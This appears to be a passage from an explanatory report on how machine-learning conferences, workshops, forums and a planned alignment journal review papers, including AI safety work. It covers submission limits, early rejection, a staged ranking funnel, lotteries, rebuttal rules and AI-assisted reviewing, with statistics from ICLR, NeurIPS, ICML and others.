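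We can't estimate acceptance rates from these three papers, since they are well known partly because they succeeded. A similar paper that had three sceptical reviewers and received little attention afterwards would not come to mind as an example.

It is also hard to find a famous safety paper that one conference rejected and another accepted, because proceedings and preprint pages don't list earlier rejections. A reader could trace rejected ICLR submissions, which stay public, but not most papers rejected by NeurIPS or ICML.

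### Position papers, workshops and forums

A conference's main track is only one way to get safety work recognised, and people at each venue check different things.

ICML has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view about machine learning instead of reporting new research. Reviewers first check whether the paper takes a position, whether the title states it, and whether the main text has the mandatory section on alternative views, which must answer at least one credible opposing position. They then rate from 1 to 4 how well the paper supports its position and how significant it is. ICML tells them not to comment on whether they agree with the position.

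ICML's position paper track suits conceptual alignment research better than the main track does. A reviewer who thinks fears about future AI are overblown can still acknowledge a good argument for them, though that opinion can affect the significance rating. Papers that present a method without a real argument don't qualify, and ICML tells authors to submit them to the main track.

The position track doesn't favour alignment researchers either. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor’s Toolkit*, by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, won ICML's 2026 award for an outstanding position paper, according to arxiviq's summary. It shows how governments could use alignment methods, such as filtering training data or a model's answers, for censorship.

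Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference. The conference reviews each workshop's proposal, and the workshop's organisers choose the papers. For its 2026 workshops, whose topics included alignment, ICLR (2026) had at least three reviewers read each proposal. The workshop chairs then checked the reviews for errors and tried to avoid overlap between workshops in topics, speakers and organisers. Acceptance at a workshop therefore shows that its organisers found the paper interesting. Workshops set their own standards, and many accept unfinished work so that authors can get comments early.

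Preprints are posted without peer review, and moderators of preprint servers check little beyond whether the text looks like a research paper in the right subject. AI companies also publish safety findings on their own websites, sometimes in great detail, after whatever internal checks they choose. Outsiders may not be able to repeat the experiments if the model isn't public.

On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, and the related site LessWrong, readers review posts in public after they are published. A post can get several expert comments in a day or none at all, and nobody has to answer them. Readers' votes make some posts more visible, but the votes reflect interest as much as correctness. Nobody issues a decision that a funder or university could easily use.

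Publishing on a forum first may also weaken anonymity at a conference, because double-blind review achieves little if a reviewer or area chair has already read the argument under its author's name. ICLR authors in any subject may post preprints before the decision, but those in a field that also debates its ideas on forums are especially likely to be recognized.

### A journal for alignment research

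A group of researchers is building the Alignment Journal to fill the gap between forums and conferences. *An Alignment Journal* explains that the present system underserves foundational alignment research. The researchers plan to start with conceptual and theoretical papers, which seem to fit conference score forms worst.

The journal will pay its reviewers, and for each accepted paper a reviewer will write a short public review covering the paper's strengths, weaknesses, caveats and relation to earlier work. *An alignment journal features and policies* argues that this information disappears when a journal reduces its reviews to accept or reject. A mean of 2.33 on ICLR's four-level scale is a more extreme case, since it could come from three lukewarm reviewers or from one enthusiast and two doubters.

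They also want software to suggest reviewers, check reviewers' comments against the paper, and warn authors about likely objections before review starts. If this worked, it would prevent some of the misunderstandings that conference authors correct in their rebuttals.

According to *The alignment journal organization personnel and scope*, the journal has eight senior editors, who make the scholarly decisions, and two managing editors. Its website will show manuscripts under review, and people can volunteer to review a particular paper. The editors planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The journal is too new to have a track record, and paying reviewers will be harder if it approaches the size of a conference.

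### Is conference acceptance worth the trouble?

The main argument for putting safety papers through peer review is that acceptance marks a paper as credible for people who can't judge it themselves, which is a reason ICLR's chairs give for peer review in general. Safety research has many such readers because governments write rules about safety. The journal's founders similarly say they want to make the best alignment research legible to funders and to researchers in neighbouring fields. Younger researchers also need accepted papers to get academic jobs.

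Conferences also put the work in front of people who weren't looking for it. A machine learning researcher who never reads the Alignment Forum might still come across a talk on emergent misalignment at ICML. Having to convince reviewers who don't share the field's assumptions can also expose weak steps that forum readers would let pass.

The arguments against are mostly about time and noise. Arbuzov and colleagues think hiring committees and funders read too much into an ICLR acceptance. In their simulation of ICLR 2027, the conference rejects a quarter of the papers in the top tenth by quality, while a paper exactly at the acceptance line has a 40% chance of getting in. If that borderline paper is sent to three such conferences and the decisions are independent, it has a 78% chance of being accepted by at least one. Persistence then counts for nearly as much as quality, which favours groups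 that can wait a year and keep revising.

Low first scores may also lead authors to withdraw good papers. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate with a model that roughly 9% of the papers withdrawn from ICLR 2025, about 256, were in the top quarter by quality. They assume that authors decided whether to withdraw based only on their mean score. An author who already has a preprint and readers on a forum has less reason to stay and argue with an uninterested reviewer than one who needs the publication for a job.

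Delay matters more for safety research on models already in use than for research in most fields. A jailbreak that works today may be useless by the time a conference takes place. Posting a preprint immediately and submitting it afterwards avoids most of the delay. Ngo and colleagues did this, though it made them less anonymous.

No study seems to have compared the influence of peer-reviewed and unreviewed safety research. Citation counts wouldn't easily settle the question because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, acceptance brings visibility through talks and proceedings, so accepted papers would get more citations even if reviewers had picked them at random. A fairer comparison would follow papers just above and just below the acceptance line at the same conference, where acceptance depends a good deal on chance. ICLR has enough borderline papers for this across all subjects, but it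 might have too few on safety to detect anything except a large effect.

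## Which changes to the process have been tried or proposed, and what did they achieve?

Penalties for negligent reviewers and authors' rankings of their own papers add to the standard procedure, in which every paper gets three or four full reviews, a rebuttal and a decision. Conferences have also begun to change that procedure, mostly because they receive more papers than their reviewers can handle. They have measured the effects of only a few of these changes.

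### Fewer submissions

For 2027, ICLR limited each author to 20 submissions, only one of which could lack an eligible reviewer among its authors. An eligible reviewer is someone with a paper accepted at one of the major conferences or journals on ICLR's list. ICLR warned that it would desk-reject excess papers at random.

The one-paper limit is a response to the shortage of reviewers. About a fifth of ICLR 2026 submissions had no author among the reviewers, and about 40% of those had an author with several such papers. If those authors had two each, the new limit would have removed one of each pair, or about 4% of all submissions. The 20-paper limit affects far fewer people. ICLR reports that under 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026 and that nobody had more than 20 papers accepted. The chairs doubt that anyone can contribute meaningfully to 20 papers, but they set the limit that high because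 junior researchers can't always control how many papers their supervisors add them to.

Despite the limits, the number of ICLR papers with public ratings more than doubled, from 18,791 the year before to 40,458 by early November. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that growth at the 2023–2025 rate would have produced about 26,400. The number might have been even higher without the limits, and the chairs plan to share data on how the limits worked.

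In a simulation based on the NeurIPS experiments, Arbuzov and colleagues found that the one-paper rule blocks 3.6% of papers and saves about 4% of reviewing hours. With the rule, the simulated conference accepts 89% of the best papers (the top 3%), compared with 91% without it. Authors in their first round lead 76% of the blocked papers, though they make up 29% of authors.

The simulation probably understates the benefit, because its blocked papers are about as good as the others. At the real ICLR 2026, papers with no author among the reviewers passed review at half the usual rate. The chairs also acknowledge that the rule restricts established researchers from other fields and tempts qualified reviewers to sell or give away their names as co-authors.

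CVPR is adopting the same one-paper rule for 2027 and keeping its limit of 25 papers per author. Limits at other conferences go as low as seven, according to *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025), which argues that conferences reject more papers than necessary when they enforce these limits. If two authors are each one paper over the limit and share a paper, rejecting that paper brings both within the limit, but a random draw may reject two papers. Using eleven years of ICLR data, the study estimates that choosing better which papers to reject could avoid up to 19% of such rejections.

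Submissions to ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service shared by language-processing conferences, rose from 10,518 in January to 17,087 in May, while its pool of reviewers grew only from 8,633 to 10,636 (*An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle*, 2026). The editors raised the reviewing load on authors with several submissions and lowered the qualifications for reviewers, and they conceded that this might make reviews worse.

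Since October, ACL Rolling Review has reviewed only as many papers as it has reviewers for, under its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026). Each submission must name a qualified person who will review or chair, and nobody can do this for more than two papers. Submissions without such a person enter a lottery for the remaining places, and those not chosen are rejected without review. People asked the organisers to let newcomers submit one paper without naming a reviewer. The organisers refused because 38% of the May submissions had named no reviewer, and most of their authors had submitted only one paper. If ICLR's newcomers are similar, its one-paper limit leaves most of the problem unsolved.

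In October, the preprint server arXiv also began limiting each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap, after receiving 40,363 papers in September, twice as many as two years earlier (Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*).

### More reviews

ICLR 2027 papers had an average of 3.09 reviews each in early November, compared with about 3.9 a year earlier. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that returning to the earlier average would take about 33,000 more reviews. At three hours per review, that is about 50 working years, on top of the 188 that the first round took. In their simulation, the extra reviews raise the share of accepted papers that deserve acceptance from 58.5% to 60.8%.

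With about 12,900 places, a gain of 2.3 points means roughly 300 better choices, each requiring 110 extra reviews. So many are needed because most of the extra reviews go to papers that the conference would accept or reject anyway. The extra reviewers might also be worse than the current ones, since a conference already short of qualified people would have to recruit from a wider pool.

Reviews could instead be added only where the decision is close. A fourth review for each of the 8,557 three-review papers tied at a mean of 2.33 would take about a quarter as many reviews, but more than half of those papers would probably get another 2 and remain tied.

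### Rejecting weak papers early

Conferences can also save effort by rejecting weak papers before they get a full set of reviews. *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues, 2022) describes how AAAI, a large general AI conference, did this in 2021. Each paper first got two reviews. AAAI rejected the paper if both reviewers were confident and recommended rejection, and otherwise found at least two more reviewers for it.

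Arbuzov and colleagues report that AAAI rejected 2,615 of 7,133 papers (37%) in the first phase, and that a natural experiment suggested 2.9% of these, about 76 papers, would otherwise have been accepted. By comparison, a paper that one NeurIPS committee rejected in 2021 had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other, so AAAI's early rejections were fairly safe. The main drawbacks are that organisers have to chase reviewers twice and that authors rejected in the first phase can't answer mistaken reviews.

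The Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) introduced a similar rule in 2026 but kept a full set of reviews. If no reviewer or area chair rates a paper weak accept or higher, the senior chairs may reject it without a rebuttal. CoRL reasons that a rebuttal rarely changes the outcome for such papers. It asked reviewers to consider whether the authors could fix the problem before giving a low score, and to write reviews that can stand alone if the authors don't get to reply.

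ICLR data give a rough idea of what early rejection might do elsewhere. By the noise model's estimates, about half of the three-review papers at ICLR 2027 have no rating above 2. In 2025, about a tenth of the papers ICLR accepted had first-round scores in the lower half. Rejecting that whole half before discussion would save thousands of authors and reviewers time, but it would replace roughly one accepted paper in ten. Some of those papers may have deserved their late rise, and others may have been lucky. Reviewers may also start giving higher scores if they know a low one can end a paper's chances.

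Some conferences reject papers after a quick check, without full review. In 2020, NeurIPS rejected 11% of submissions after area chairs only skimmed them, but dropped the practice the next year after complaints. CSCW, a conference on how people work together using computers, has an "assisted desk reject" phase that removed about half of the 637 papers in one recent cycle.

### The staged funnel

Arbuzov and colleagues propose a more radical version of early rejection in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*. It has four steps:

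1. An AI system checks that each paper is clearly written and free of basic errors, and turns back about a fifth.
2. The AI drafts a short summary of each remaining paper in a fixed format (problem, idea, claimed result and evidence), and the authors correct it.
3. Authors of other submissions each sort sets of ten summaries from best to worst, until 20 people have ranked each paper.
4. The top 30% of submissions get three full reviews, which check the claims and contribute to the final ranking.

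The funnel is more accurate because it averages more judgments. If a single judgment has a noise variance of 2.45, the value Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to NeurIPS, the error variance is 2.45/3 = 0.82 for the average of three reviews and 2.45/20 = 0.12 for the average of 20 sorts. Sorting a set takes about an hour and a full review takes two, so they put the total at 3.4 expert hours per submission instead of 6. That would have saved about 80,000 hours at NeurIPS 2026, which had 30,709 submissions. When they reran the simulation with ICLR 2027's noise, the funnel found 76% of the papers in the best quarter, compared with 53% for ICLR's current arrangement.

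The estimated savings are somewhat optimistic. They exclude any time spent on the AI check and the half hour that authors would spend correcting each summary, which would bring the total to about 3.8 hours per submission. When ICLR used software to find invented references in 2026, the software raised so many false alarms that at least three people checked each flagged paper (ICLR).

The funnel's accuracy depends on the untested assumption that an author sorting short summaries judges a paper as well as a reviewer who reads all of it. In the original simulation, the funnel accepted 95.5% of papers that rank between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% today. When Arbuzov and colleagues made each sort three times as noisy as a full review, it still accepted 85.8%.

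Errors that readers share are a greater problem, because averaging can't remove them. If a summary makes a weak result sound important, all 20 readers may be misled in the same way. When the simulation treats part of the noise as shared, the figure falls to 81.5%. The simulation also doesn't model authors who rank their rivals low, and it can't show whether sorting favours safe ideas that are easy to summarise.

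There is some practical evidence for the parts of the design. The ALMA observatory in Chile has its applicants rank each other's proposals for telescope time, ten at a time. Their rankings varied about as much as rankings simulated from panel members' independent scores, although panels agreed slightly better after discussion. But ALMA's applicants read whole proposals. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation required four-page preliminary proposals from 2012 and turned down about three quarters of them at that stage. Reviewers' workload fell by 26% in one division and 18% in the other, but it also fell by 24% in comparable programs that hadn't made the change.

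Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker also wrote the study that found rising noise at ICLR, and both papers use the same model. If the model exaggerates how badly reviewers sort papers, it will also exaggerate how much the funnel would help. The funnel would also leave authors without a written review from a person if their papers don't reach the final stage.

### Drawing lots among borderline papers

If reviewers can't tell a group of papers apart, a conference could admit some of them at random. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall proposed a similar system for research funding in 2016, in which reviewers would identify the proposals with merit and a lottery would choose among them. The Swiss National Science Foundation has adopted a version of this. It uses reviewers' scores to estimate a range of plausible ranks for each proposal, and proposals whose range overlaps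 the funding line enter a lottery.

A lottery among papers with nearly tied scores would save area chairs the time they spend finding reasons to choose between them, and would stop fashion or famous names from influencing those choices. It would also show hiring committees that chance had decided some of the acceptances. The main objection is that area chairs know more than the scores show. For example, a chair may have read that one of two tied papers has a doubtful proof, and a lottery would ignore this unless the chair could remove the paper first.

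A conference could hold a lottery among the papers whose decisions area chairs would be content to see reversed. These made up about 18% of submissions at NeurIPS 2021, and a lottery would have accepted a little over a third of them. No large machine learning conference seems to have tried a lottery for acceptance, although ACL Rolling Review now uses one to decide which papers get reviews.

### Shorter or more structured rebuttals

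For 2027, FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, combines rebuttals with paper revisions (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*), so reviewers can judge the corrected paper instead of a promise to correct it. The change moves FAccT in the same direction as CHI, which replaced rebuttals with resubmission.

Other conferences have kept the rebuttal but restricted it. CoRL's *instruction for reviews* for 2025 allowed one page and asked authors to correct factual errors instead of adding results. In 2026 CoRL let authors use the page to address the reviewers' main concerns and added a required box in which each reviewer says whether the rebuttal resolved them. ICML limits the number and length of messages and requires a final justification. AISTATS's *Call for Papers* for 2027 gives authors a week to write a rebuttal before a separate discussion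 of about ten days.

None of these conferences seems to have published a comparison of its decisions before and after the change, and the best available evidence is indirect. At NeurIPS 2021, rebuttals and discussion together hardly increased agreement between the two committees, so a shorter exchange probably wouldn't make selection much less consistent. It could still hurt an author whose reviewer misread the paper. Limiting rebuttals to factual errors protects that author and spares everyone else a week of rushed experiments, but it also prevents authors from presenting useful new results.

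### Reviewing all year round

Journal editors compare each paper with a standard instead of with thousands of other papers, so nobody has to break ties at a cutoff. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) takes submissions at any time. Its editors said at its launch that they had over 1,500 reviewers but could handle only 150 papers a month because they limited each reviewer's load. If more arrived, TMLR would pause submissions to avoid overloading reviewers.

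The journal TMLR is also dealing with growth, and in 2026 it introduced annual limits per author. When one of its editors interviewed authors from ten submissions headed for desk rejection, most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their own work. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that from January 2027 some authors will have to pass an automated interview before review. Every author will also have to explain how the paper fits their wider research plans.

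TMLR's editors are also raising the journal's standard. It has required, roughly, that a paper go beyond a typical class project. Because AI lets students do much more, work that a few generic prompts could produce will now count as a class project. This is sensible, but it means that even a journal's standard depends on what other people can produce.

After ACL Rolling Review has reviewed a paper, its authors can submit it with the reviews to any participating conference. A rejected paper therefore needn't start again with new reviewers, which should save work. In one simulation of journals, sharing reviews gave results at least as good with far less reviewer time. But authors still crowd into the cycles before the biggest conferences, as they did in May, and the editors have asked them to use quieter cycles.

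### Help from AI

NeurIPS ran a randomised experiment on AI assistance in 2026. For each paper, participating reviewers worked without a language model, with a model and little guidance, or with a model and more structured guidance. They used the model through an OpenReview interface that recorded the exchange. Area chairs rated the reviews without knowing how each had been produced. Reviewers and authors both had to consent, so the results may not apply to reviewers who would have declined. NeurIPS has not yet published the results.

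ICML randomly assigned some reviewers to one of its two policies on language models, one banning them and the other allowing limited help. According to Dudík, the policy had almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or decisions, though reviews were 5.5–7% longer where models were allowed. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a model anyway, and 36.5% of the others admitted a use that their policy forbade. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the rules, and the effect of the models themselves could be larger because the two groups' behaviour differed less than the rules did.

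AAAI 2026 gave all 22,977 papers in full review an AI-written review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores and replaced no human reviewers, so they can't have reduced reviewers' workload. Arbuzov and colleagues report that in 5,834 survey responses, 53.9% called the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. AISTATS 2027 and TMLR have adopted similar reviews. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes a study that compares how useful and accurate different AI tools' reviews are.

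Agents4Science, a small venue for papers written mainly by AI, gave models more power by letting them screen submissions. Three models scored 253 papers, and only the 79 with the highest average scores went to human experts, who accepted 48. The experts didn't see the other 174, so nobody knows how many of those they would have considered good.

A common objection to AI reviewing is that models may share the prejudices that anonymous review is meant to prevent. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) varied the author details and found that AI-written reviews consistently favoured authors from highly ranked institutions. A conference can hide these details, as it does from human reviewers, but a model may still recognise a paper from a preprint.

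Authors can use AI too. Before ICML 2026, they received private comments on about 4,500 papers from Google's Paper Assistant Tool (ICML). ICLR offered the tool for 2027, and *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of earlier users. At ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said it had found a significant gap that took over an hour to fix. These are volunteers' own reports, but correcting an error before submission is better than correcting it in a rebuttal. Selection might become harder, though, because if everyone fixes the obvious flaws, papers will differ less in quality and reviewers' disagreements will matter more.

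### What each change could affect

The table shows the likely effect of each change on reviewers' workload, on noise, on ties at the acceptance line and on unanswered rebuttals. Many entries are inferences from the evidence above, because few conferences have measured the results.

| Change | Workload | Noise | Ties | Unanswered rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submission limits | Slightly lower | Little change | No change | Slightly fewer |
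| One more review for every paper | Much higher | Slightly lower | Fewer | Probably more |
| Early rejection | Lower | Little change | No change | Fewer, as fewer authors reply |
| Staged funnel | Much lower | Much lower if short summaries work | Far fewer | Depends on whether finalists may reply |
| Lottery for borderline papers | Slightly lower for area chairs | No change | Settled by chance | No change |
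| Restricted rebuttal | Lower | Probably little change | No change | Fewer if reviewers must respond |
| Rolling review | Lower if reviews carry over | Unknown | None at a journal | Fewer if deadlines are flexible |
| AI reviews alongside human ones | No change | Unknown | No change | No change |

A conference could stop reviewing some papers after two reviews and give extra reviews to papers with tied scores. If ICLR 2027 had stopped after two reviews for the same share of papers as AAAI did, it would have needed about 15,000 fewer reviews. That is more than enough for a fourth review of every three-review paper tied at 2.33, without increasing the total number of reviews. But authors would have had no chance to reply to the reviews of about 15,000 papers.
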